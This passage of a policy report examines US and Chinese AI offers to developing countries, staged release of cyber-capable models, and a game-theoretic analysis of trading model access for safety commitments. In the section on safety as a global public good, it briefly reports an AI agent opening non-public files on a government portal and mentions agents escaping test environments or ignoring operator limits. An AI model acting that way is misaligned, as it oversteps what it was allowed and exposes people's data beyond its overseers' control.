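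Malaysian officials might also compare this with how Washington treats China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional data in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Approved sales may not go through, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says China has ordered few H200s, the best chip it is allowed to buy. Still, the approvals make it harder to argue that third countries must accept losses to deny China computing power.

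DR Congo is in a worse position. It is on the American list of arms-embargoed countries, along with Haiti, Cambodia, the Central African Republic and Afghanistan, so the rule treats its companies like Chinese ones. This makes little difference today, because hardly any Congolese company could use 750 H100s. But none of these countries was embargoed for anything it had done with AI.

The rule may not last in its present form. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, and asked Congress for new powers to regulate it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The comment period runs until January 2027. The United States has had three chip policies in two years, which makes it hard for developing countries to plan a data centre around any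 of them.

### Washington's case against global AI governance

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would stifle it. He also called AI almost completely good but with "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

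Vice President JD Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That September, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and that progress depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations.

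The argument against a world regulator is stronger than its slogans suggest. Such a regulator would need the consent of governments that distrust one another, so its rules might come late and be hard to correct. If AI can do even part of what the World Bank expects for poor countries, a few years of delay would deprive them of large benefits. Authoritarian governments would also have a say in the rules. The appeal to sovereignty resembles India's demand that each nation shape its own AI.

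But the United States doesn't leave other countries to govern themselves either. The November rule applies to data centres in Jakarta and São Paulo, though Indonesians and Brazilians had no vote on it. Washington objects to rules that it would have to share with others. Its argument also leaves out how a country could protect itself from a failure in a model that an American company built and tested under American supervision alone.

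### China's offer

China tells developing countries that a few rich states are trying to keep AI to themselves. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in October 2023, China asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their size or political system, opposed technological barriers and exclusive blocs, and called for a stronger voice for developing countries. It also supported human control and risk-based testing. In July 2025 China added an action plan on more practical topics, such as computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source models and capacity-building.

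In the same month, China proposed WAICO, which Pakistan's foreign minister later praised at the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The founders include Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states. Those six countries, the two regional totals and China add up to 29, so the founders seem to include no EU or G7 members, unless the regional totals include one.

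WAICO is more than a proposal, but not yet much of an institution. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no budget, voting rules or powers over members. Even if every founder were a developing country, they would make up less than a quarter of all developing countries. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, and at the conference that followed called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United States has no comparable organisation for developing countries to join.

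Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be fewer than 40 places per country. That could be enough to train most of a small state's AI regulators, if they are the ones sent, but it won't do much to train a wider workforce.

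Open-weight models are a larger part of China's offer. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies. According to The Daily Jagran, he wanted to give developing countries an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems. This costs China very little, since its companies release such models anyway and another copy is free. But open-weight models also give China less control over users than a paid service would.

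China finds it harder than the United States to supply AI hardware. Bessent says that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He is not a neutral source, but Chinese companies still apply to buy second-tier American chips, which is consistent with his claim. Huawei showed a new system for large data centres at the Shanghai conference, but every system China exports leaves one fewer for its own developers. When Chinese companies do build infrastructure abroad, state-backed finance and years of diplomacy help them most in countries with little capital, according to *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a Consensus Drift blog post that is sympathetic to the American programme's aims.

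### What each side asks in return

The American terms are more explicit. A buyer of a full package must count as "trusted", and the package contains no Chinese components. A data centre that wants American chips must know who its customers are and limit how much computing capacity it rents to Chinese ones. China has published no equivalent demand that its partners avoid American technology. Its gains from WAICO are mostly political. At the Shanghai conference, Xi also spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI, by which he in practice meant export controls. Every country that agrees makes those controls look less legitimate. The terms of individual Chinese loans and data-centre contracts may be stricter, but governments seldom publish them.

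The American conditions cover security but not safety. Cybersecurity is one of the five layers in a package, and the chip rules address diversion. Nothing in the published terms requires a buyer to test a medical model before using it on patients, or to report an accident. On the Chinese side, WAICO's founding agreement lists safety among its aims, and Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, but neither makes safety a condition for getting a training place or a model.

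There are two plausible reasons for this. A supplier that adds a safety condition makes its offer less attractive than its rival's. Both governments may also think that developing countries are not the main source of safety risk, since these countries mostly use models from American and Chinese companies. If so, commitments by the frontier AI states themselves would be more useful.

### Does the rivalry help developing countries?

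Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the rivalry between the United States and China to turn benefit sharing into a contest for influence, rather like foreign aid. Developing countries would have to choose between suppliers, and power would become even more concentrated in the two leading states.

Some evidence supports the opposite view, that competition improves the offers. The American programme exists largely to persuade foreign buyers not to choose Chinese AI, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports. In April 2026 CNAS (2026) urged Washington to prepare a minimally acceptable offer for countries that care about AI sovereignty, "lest they turn to more accommodating alternatives". It recommended commitments on security, resilience, openness and partnership. Most of this think tank advice has yet to appear in buyers' contracts, but it is the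 kind of response one would expect competition to produce.

The gains will probably be uneven, because suppliers improve their offers to countries they want and might lose. Indonesia is such a country, with a large market and good relations with both sides. Suppliers have little reason to offer better terms to a country that can realistically buy from only one side, or to a poor country that neither side is trying to win. Many low-income countries are in more danger of being ignored by both sides than of having to choose between them.

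Whether a country has to choose a side depends on the technology. Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO in July and still buy American technology. In November both were on the new list of countries that need chip licences. This does not appear to be a punishment for joining, since the reason given in the rule is diversion and the list also includes Singapore, a close American security partner. Countries can still work with both sides in diplomacy. They can mostly do so with models as well, since a ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips.

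Developing countries are starting to have to choose between the United States and China on compute. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who wants a steady supply of American chips now has to turn away large Chinese customers or ask the US government for permission to serve them. Since Chinese chips are scarce and generally worse, most owners will presumably give up the customers.

### What the US-China dialogue means for everyone else

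On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account.

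Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not say what these are. The most specific result is Bessent's statement that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Until someone publishes a text, it is safer to treat this as a shared intention than as a commitment.

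Other states could benefit a good deal. A war between the United States and China that an AI system helped to start would harm everyone. Better testing would also help countries that cannot test frontier models themselves.

But the published accounts don't mention any right for third countries to receive information. Suppose a Chinese company discovers a flaw in one of its models that lets criminals break into the systems of banks that use it. The Chinese government could warn Washington through the channel while banks in Nairobi that use the same model received no warning. A regional body such as the African Union could ask for copies of such warnings, and the two governments would have little reason to refuse unless they wanted to keep the incident secret.

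If the United States and China agreed on which models are too dangerous to share, developing countries could no longer get from one what the other refused. Withholding a model might be right if it can design a pathogen, but it is also what Pakistan meant by gatekeeping. The two governments are far from such an agreement. They still disagree about chips, and Trump denounced globalist regulation during the same visit on which he discussed guardrails with Xi. He seems willing to discuss limits with the one government whose AI he has reason to fear, and few developing countries can give him a similar reason to negotiate.

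Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. India, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the G20 and could raise the matter there, but most other developing countries have no seat of their own.

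## Where do interests in access, safety and security coincide, and where do they conflict?

Frontier AI states and developing countries both benefit when more people use AI, and would both be harmed if a powerful system escaped its operators' control. They disagree mostly about who should build AI, which failures to fix first, and who may use models that can break into computer networks.

### Access to AI products and to an AI industry

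By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures exclude people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations is wider.

Other figures make AI use look more even across countries. More than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries, but so do most of the world's people, and the World Bank counts China as a developing country. The Bank also found that about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But its survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers, so it missed the self-employed,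 who make up more than half of all workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

The gap begins with electricity and internet access. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular power and 68% had no consistent internet connection. The gap in compute is so large that most countries could not close it by spending more. The Bank expects five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to invest about $775 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. That is more than Argentina's 2025 GDP of $681 billion.

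In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that developing economies can sustain from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. After ten years at that rate, their economies would be about 8% larger than without AI, a gain equal to roughly two years of ordinary growth. The slogan in the report's foreword, "a century of development in a decade", refers to how fast AI could extend medical, legal, educational and farming services to people who lack them. It could be true of those services even though the projected income gain, while large, is far smaller than a century's growth.

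The estimates for Africa are lower and depend heavily on policy. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IMF economists, estimates that AI could raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by between 0.2% and 2.1% over a decade. The higher figure corresponds to the 4% gain in output that the IMF publicised in July. Reaching it would require AI to spread faster and into more industries, which in turn requires better electricity, connectivity and skills. The lower figure, which assumes that conditions stay as they are, is described as "little more than a rounding error" in *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), an article by IMF authors for Inter Press Service.

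Interests conflict even in the optimistic scenario. The World Bank expects AI to raise growth in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%, a gain three times that of developing countries. Developing economies' growth lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Both groups would be richer than without AI, but poor countries would catch up more slowly. Governments that want better clinics should welcome this outcome, though they may not if they care about their standing relative to rich countries.

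Both sides want more customers for AI. An American company earns money when a clinic in Ghana subscribes to its service, and the clinic presumably subscribes because the service is worth more to it than the price. But a company can want to sell AI to a country without wanting that country to have its own AI industry. The World Bank distinguishes three ways for a country to benefit from AI, and a foreign supplier has less interest in each one than in the one before.

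**Adopting** means using tools that already exist. Here the interests of buyer and seller are closest, although they still disagree about the price.

**Adapting** means changing a tool to suit local languages, laws and conditions. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Its maker would probably want to improve it, since it could then sell more. But a local company might instead adapt a free open-weight model, and the foreign maker would lose the sale. The Bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries their largest gains, so a lot of money depends on who does it.

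**Advancing** means building new models from scratch. The Indian company Sarvam AI has started to do this, and Lelapa AI did it in Africa with InkubaLM, a model trained on five African languages. Such companies compete with foreign model developers.

Companies in a frontier AI state have different interests in whether developing countries build their own AI. If Indian developers train more models, OpenAI may lose customers while Nvidia sells more chips. Chipmakers are therefore natural allies of developing countries that want their own AI industries, unless export controls block the sales.

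Buyers and sellers also disagree about how easy it should be to change supplier. The World Bank advises developing countries to buy from several countries and to make sure they can replace one component without rebuilding the whole system. It points to India's UPI and Brazil's Pix as models, since these payment networks let many banks and apps use the same underlying system. Suppliers benefit when switching is harder, because a company can't raise its price much at the next renewal if a tax office can replace its chatbot in a week.

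### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A stable climate is an example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* how far AI safety fits this description. If a developer in California works out how to stop its AI agents from leaving their test environment, people in Dhaka are safer too. The developer can't exclude them from this protection, and protecting them doesn't make Californians less safe.

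Markets tend to supply too little AI safety, because the developer pays for all of the work and receives only part of the benefit. Governments have a similar reason to leave the work to others. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few powerful states may gain enough from safety to pay for it even if nobody else contributes. If the United States makes frontier models safer purely to protect Americans, developing countries benefit without bargaining for it.

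What a developing country can contribute depends on the kind of safety problem. Blomquist and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Best shot:** one breakthrough is enough for everyone, such as a reliable method of proving that a program will behave as intended. Whoever has the best researchers should work on it, and most developing countries can only benefit.
- **Weakest link:** the least careful country determines how safe everyone is. If a developer can escape strict rules by moving, one permissive government can undo the work of the others.
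- **Combined effort:** many countries have to contribute, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Common standards for testing AI are an example.

Frontier AI states most need developing countries' cooperation on weakest-link problems, where everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest safeguards. Few developing countries could now host a company that trains a frontier model, so this need is limited, but it will grow if training becomes cheaper or data centres spread.

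Harm crosses borders because an AI agent can reach any computer connected to the internet, wherever its developer is based. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The developer was American, so the United States was better placed than Australia to prevent another such incident. One case cannot show how common these incidents are, and Australia is a rich country with a capable government, but an agent like that could also have reached a portal in Bangladesh or Peru. According to The Straits Times, several safety breaches had added to the concern that leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America expressed at the UN in September.

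Frontier AI states and developing countries both want AI agents to stay within the limits their operators set. The American government would want this even if it didn't care about Bangladesh at all, because an agent that ignores its limits can also open files in Washington without permission.

Frontier AI states and developing countries have less of a shared interest when an AI system fails only under local conditions. The World Bank describes a British AI system for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 that became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. Another tool, which screens diabetics for eye damage, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. Fixing such problems helps few people beyond the clinics' own patients, so it isn't much of a global public good. A frontier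 AI state gains almost nothing from paying for it, and the developer gains only if the clinics are profitable customers.

Local failures also attract less attention. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) argued that harms such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data work fall disproportionately on developing countries, and that researchers document them too little. It called on the AI Impact Summit in India to commission a report, led by these countries, on AI's uses and harms there. Many governments could not supply the evidence on their own. In a World Bank survey, more than half of the public agencies had no way to evaluate how well their AI systems performed.

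Safety rules can also be too expensive for small developers. Suppose a rule requires developers to run a $1 million test on every model before releasing it. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could easily afford the test, but a start-up in Kigali would have to close. Blomquist and colleagues compare the worry about such rules to the fear in climate negotiations that emissions limits would hold back poor countries' industries. A rule that applies only to the most capable models would avoid most of this problem, because the start-up is presumably not building one.

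A harder conflict arises because some safety research also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which can help an inspector find a hidden fault but can also help a developer build a stronger system. They think governments can share other things with less risk, such as testing procedures, incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content. A developing country might therefore get the tests but still depend on the developer to repair a model that failed them, because it would lack the research needed to do so itself.

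### Are poorer countries more exposed?

No developer can make its models completely harmless, so societies also have to protect themselves. They can repair vulnerable software, improve hospitals, teach people to recognise fake videos and compensate victims. Most of these measures require money, trained staff and public institutions that people trust, and poor countries have less of all three. A model could therefore be tolerably safe for Canada, where hospitals have security teams and backup systems, and still do serious harm in Malawi. On this argument, a developer that releases a model because rich countries can cope with it is risking the safety of people in poorer ones.

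Some evidence suggests that developing countries are less able to defend themselves against the misuse of AI. The World Bank warns that criminals can use AI to attack old computer systems in countries with little capacity to detect the attack. In 2025, Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for 750 million, about four times as many per person. Fact-checkers are only one defence against disinformation, though, and perhaps not the most important one. The poorest countries are also badly placed to pay for better defences. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) cites World Bank economists who say these countries are burdened by debt and weak investment after a decade of shocks.

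The damage could also outlast any single attack. For example, if criminals with AI tools kept breaking into a digital bank that a country was building itself, and customers left, the government might buy a finished, well-protected system from a foreign company. The country would get a safe bank, but its engineers would never learn to build one, and the foreign company could charge more each year.

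Poor countries have fewer computers to attack. A clinic that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to a hacker. But this protection disappears as a country adopts AI, because most of the gains that the World Bank describes depend on digital records and connections. The countries most at risk may be those in the middle, which have moved their payments and public services online but have not yet learned to defend them. Developing countries such as India and DR Congo therefore differ greatly in their exposure.

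The main reply to the argument about exposure is that developing countries have more urgent problems. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to the bank's report that they should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity, and ask instead whether they will again be late to a technological revolution. One Indian AI system detects tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. A health minister whose patients are dying of the disease has good reason to spend the next million dollars on such a tool rather than on preparing for a rogue AI that may never exist.

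Gill's argument is persuasive about how a poor government should spend its own money, but much less so about what it should ask of others. Asking the United States to test frontier models more carefully takes a few hours of a Bangladeshi diplomat's time and nothing from the tuberculosis budget. It would be a bad idea only if the tests delayed AI that Bangladesh needs or raised its price. So the two positions conflict over slowing AI down, but hardly at all over making it safer at the developer's expense.

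### Security and the restricted release of cyber models

No government wants criminals or hostile states to have AI that can break into its computer networks, so frontier AI states and developing countries share a strong interest in keeping such models from attackers. But defenders need the same models, so keeping a model secret also deprives them of it, and publishing it helps attackers as well.

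A staged release is a compromise between access and security. The developer first gives the model to selected defenders, such as software makers, banks and security agencies, who use it to find and repair software flaws. Once the most dangerous flaws are gone, the developer releases the model more widely. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI started with a limited group of organisations in September and said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

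A country can benefit from such a release without being included in it. If the maker of a widely used operating system uses the model to find a flaw and issues a patch, a bank in Nairobi that installs the patch is as well protected against that flaw as a bank in New York. This part of security is close to a public good, which gives developing countries a reason to accept some restrictions even if none of their own institutions has access.

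But many systems in developing countries would not benefit. The maker of a popular operating system won't examine a payroll program that a local contractor wrote for one ministry in 2009. Some agencies also use software so old that its maker no longer repairs it. Repairs can even make slow users less safe for a while, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If an agency takes six months to install a repair, attackers have that long to exploit the flaw.

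Excluded countries would be most exposed once the restriction stopped working, which could happen if another developer released an equally capable model or someone stole the weights. Attackers would then have the capability, and invited defenders would have had months to prepare, but everyone else would only be starting. If developers expect a restriction to fail eventually, they should admit more defenders while it holds. A staged release that reaches excluded states in time would leave them better off relative to attackers than a restriction that admits nobody else before it fails.

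A short list of recipients is safer because each additional recipient could leak. If each institution has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten institutions and about 63% with a hundred. Most developing countries would also be harmed by a leak, so they can't sensibly demand that everyone be let in.

A developer could also scan a country's software and share a list of the flaws without sharing the model. This would prevent most leaks, but the government would have to reveal its weaknesses to a foreign company, which might have to share them with its home government. A ministry in Indonesia or Pakistan could see the scan as an invitation to spy. Direct access to the model is also risky because a frontier AI state can end it, as users of Anthropic's strongest models found in June 2026.

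The strongest disagreement is about who chooses which defenders get access to the model. A company will tend to choose its largest customers and the institutions its government trusts. That may be a sensible way to protect the most computers quickly, but it could leave out a whole region. Reserving a few places for regional bodies, such as an African incident-response centre serving many states, would extend protection considerably while adding only a few possible leaks. This would work only if the centre had enough skilled people to use the model and most of the countries it served installed the patches.

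### Should developing countries want frontier AI to slow down?

Access, safety and security conflict over whether governments should slow the development of the most advanced AI. A slowdown would give researchers more time to make systems safe and defenders more time to prepare, but it would also delay some of the gains that poor countries hope for.

Waiting longer for more powerful frontier models would harm developing countries less than it first appears, because many of the tools they need already exist. The World Bank expects most of the early gains from AI to come from small models and off-the-shelf products. Its examples include Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for an hour a week gained nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, for about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some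 small farmers as much as $560. Neither tool requires a more powerful frontier model than those now available.

Shortages of electricity, internet connections and skills are the main barriers to using AI in poor countries. A pause in frontier AI development would not stop a country like Zambia from building power lines, and it would give developing countries some time to catch up. Schindler and colleagues warn that delays in adopting AI and building the infrastructure for it could lock in a widening productivity gap, but existing models could continue to spread while developers slowed work at the frontier.

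This argument has a limit, because developers usually make small models by adapting large ones, and today's cheap models rely heavily on earlier, expensive research. If frontier work stopped for two years, the free models of 2030 would probably be worse than they would otherwise be. A future model might also help find a malaria vaccine or a hardier crop, and people would die during the delay.

Whether a two-year pause would benefit developing countries depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe, as a rough calculation shows. In the World Bank's optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to developing countries' growth. If the pause delayed this whole gain by two years, the economy would be about 1.6% smaller in each later year than without the pause. If the risk is a catastrophe that would destroy the whole economy for good, the pause is worth this loss when it lowers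 that risk by more than about 1.6 percentage points. The threshold is about 0.8 points with the IMF's high estimate for Africa and about 0.04 points with its low estimate.

These figures probably overstate the loss, since a pause at the frontier would not delay all of the gain. But they also leave out that a family that can't afford food values an extra dollar now far more than its richer grandchildren will value one later, so a delay hurts the poor more than the share of output lost suggests. Nobody knows how much a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is practically impossible, or that a pause would only move research to less careful developers, should reject even a pause that would delay little of the gain.

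A slowdown could also protect some workers' jobs. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, so most workers in developing countries face little risk at present. But the threatened jobs include call centre and back-office work, which has helped India and the Philippines to grow. One large online freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, though other studies find that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing or increases it. If the fall is typical, a delay of a few years would help the Philippines a lot but do very little for a mainly agricultural country. The slowdown would also have to limit the use of current models, because they can already do much of this work.

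Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on where the limit is set. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a capability scale and the best Indian model scores 60. If a rule forbids training any model above 100, India can keep working until it catches up. If the rule forbids new models above 70 but lets the Americans keep what they already have, India will remain at least 30 points behind while the rule lasts. The lower limit could still be the right one, for example if models become able to help design a pathogen at 75. In that case, treating both countries equally would mean restricting or withdrawing the American model as well.

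The leaders would gain if they could keep using their strongest models internally while others were barred from building comparable ones. They would also gain if licences were so expensive that only large companies could afford them. Limits on chip sales would slow India but not the United States, so calling them a slowdown of frontier AI would be misleading. A pause would be harder to turn into a permanent advantage if it ended on a fixed date unless all participants renewed it.

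Pakistan's condition that control over the pace of AI must not become gatekeeping is consistent with supporting a slowdown. Blomquist and colleagues think the promise that safe AI will make everyone rich later doesn't justify developing countries ignoring how the gains are distributed. If these countries have no part in the decisions, they could lose both the early benefits and their influence over later rules. Frontier AI states have some reason to take this seriously, because a government that thinks a pause is a trick has little reason to enforce it on its own territory.

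The table shows where interests in access, safety and security coincide and where they conflict. It has a fourth row for the pace of frontier AI because pace affects all three.

| Aim | Common ground | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Access | More people and firms use AI products | Whether customers should also become competitors, and how easily they can change supplier |
| Safety | AI agents stay within the limits their operators set | Who pays to fix local failures, and whether small developers must meet costly rules |
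| Security | Attackers do not obtain the strongest cyber models | Which defenders get early access, and who chooses them |
| Pace of frontier AI | Less risk of a catastrophe that would affect every country | How much delay is acceptable, and whether the leaders accept the limits they set for others |

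## When does an exchange of access for safety commitments leave both sides better off?

A developing country gains from trading safety commitments for access if the access and the added safety are worth more to it than what it gives up by making the commitments. A frontier AI state gains if the protection it gets from those commitments is worth more to it than what it loses by sharing access. Both conditions can hold between two countries, but a deal is harder to reach when many countries share the benefits of each one's commitments.

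### Free-riding and how treaties deal with it

Much of the theory comes from research on environmental treaties. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. No country has to join, and members can leave, so the treaty lasts only if members prefer to stay. All countries gain if they all protect the ozone layer, but Barrett points out that each gains even more by free-riding, which means doing nothing while the others protect it. His two models suggest that self-enforcing treaties often achieve little.

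One remedy is a side payment, in which countries that gain a lot from a treaty pay others to join. Another is to reserve something valuable for members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used both. India was planning to make more of the restricted chemicals, but it signed in 1992 after losing the chance to trade in them with members and being promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

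A good works best as a members-only reward when the supplier can exclude outsiders and one member's use leaves plenty for the rest. Economists call this a club good, and Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks as an example. A paid AI service comes close, although every user takes up some computing power. An open-weight model does not qualify, because outsiders can download it too.

### An invented example

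This example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. There are ten developing countries and one frontier state. A developing country that joins the agreement accepts safety commitments, such as inspecting data centres and reporting accidents, which cost it 4. Each member lowers the expected harm from AI by 1 for every developing country, including itself, and by 6 for the frontier state.

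Each accession is therefore worth 16 in total, four times its cost of 4. But a country deciding alone would gain only 1 from joining, so none joins. If all ten joined, each would gain 10 at a cost of 4, leaving it 6 better off. A country that stayed out while the other nine joined would be 9 better off.

The members could threaten to end the whole agreement if anyone broke it. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a treaty that works this way. If the members cannot settle a violation, any of them can give notice, and the treaty ends nine months later. But if nine of our ten countries comply, each of the nine is still 5 better off than with no agreement, so they have good reason to forgive the tenth. One of Barrett's models rules out threats that the members would rather not carry out.

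The frontier state can solve the problem by paying countries to join. A country loses 3 by joining and the frontier state gains 6, so any payment between 3 and 6 leaves both better off. Access can be better than cash because the frontier state has already paid to develop the model. Suppose members-only access is worth 5 to a country and costs the frontier state 2. The country then gains 2 by joining, and the frontier state gains 4. If the frontier state paid 5 in cash instead, it would gain only 1.

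| Situation | Developing country's gain from joining | Frontier state's gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1 − 4 = −3 | 6 |
| Members-only access | 1 + 5 − 4 = +2 | 6 − 2 = +4 |
| A rival supplies access worth 4 to anyone | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | 6 − 2 = +4 |
| The promise of access has a 50% chance of being kept | 1 + 2.5 − 4 = −0.5 | 6 − 1 = +5 |
| Sharing adds proliferation harm of 5 | 1 + 5 − 4 = +2 | 6 − 2 − 5 = −1 |

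In the third row, a rival already supplies access worth 4 to anyone who wants it, with no conditions. The frontier state's offer then adds only 1, and a country loses 2 by joining. The frontier state could still make joining worthwhile by adding a little more than 2 in cash, and its own gain would then be almost 2.

If it doesn't, the rival's generosity leaves the developing countries worse off as a group. Each gets access worth 4 and no added safety. If all ten had joined for members-only access, each would have gained 11 (10 from safety plus 5 from access, minus the cost of 4). Yet each country is right to refuse the conditional offer, given what the others do.

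The fourth row is about trust. If the frontier state keeps its promise with probability *p*, the access is worth 5*p* to the country on average. Joining is then worthwhile for the country only if 1 + 5*p* is at least 4, so *p* must be at least 0.6. The frontier state needs less trust. If it always supplies the access, which lowers its payoff by 2, and the country honours its commitments with probability *q*, the frontier state gains as long as 6*q* is more than 2, so *q* only has to exceed one-third. Real payoffs could easily reverse which side needs more trust.

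A country would do better still by taking the access and ignoring its commitments, which would leave it with 5 instead of 2. Access therefore has to depend on members keeping their commitments, not just signing. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. It also warns that the strongest penalties, such as trade restrictions, may lack credibility and legitimacy.

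In the last row, sharing makes it more likely that dangerous capabilities reach criminals or hostile states. The frontier state should not make the offer if this adds more than 4 to its own expected harm. Below that threshold, it might make an offer that leaves other countries worse off. Suppose sharing adds 3 to the frontier state's expected harm and 2 to the expected harm of each of the nine other developing countries. The two parties to the deal still gain, but each of the nine loses 2 from proliferation and gains only 1 from the new member's commitments.

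### When a members-only offer is coercive

Limiting access to members means excluding other countries, which the frontier state may have been selling to before. Dennis and colleagues describe how this could become coercive. A frontier AI state could place new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease them for countries that sign an agreement that mainly protects the frontier state's lead.

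Suppose a country already buys access that leaves it 5 units better off than it would be without access. The frontier state cuts it off and offers to restore the access if it joins a safety agreement. Joining would leave the country only 2 units better off than having no access, but it accepts because that is better than nothing. Their interests still don't align, because the country is 3 units worse off than before the cutoff.

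The result changes if the frontier state does this to all ten countries and they all join. Each keeps access worth 5, gains 10 from safety and loses 4 by joining, so its total rises from 5 to 11. The pressure has stopped them from free-riding on one another. The gain depends, however, on how much developing countries value the added safety. If each member lowered harm by only 0.3 for every developing country, including itself, the ten would still give in, and each would end up 1 worse off than before the cut-off. To find out which case applies, a frontier AI state should ask the countries concerned, because it has an obvious motive to overestimate how much its own safety rules help them.

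### What the example leaves out

In practice, some countries' commitments are worth more to the frontier state than others'. Suppose India's are worth 30 and Malawi's only 1, and access for Malawi costs 2. The frontier state will offer India access but not Malawi, even though each of the other developing countries would benefit if Malawi joined. They would have to pay for Malawi's access themselves or insist that the frontier state include it.

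Countries also differ in how much they would give up by joining. Most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A country where no one trains such models would give up almost nothing by joining, but its promise would add little safety until someone there began to train them.

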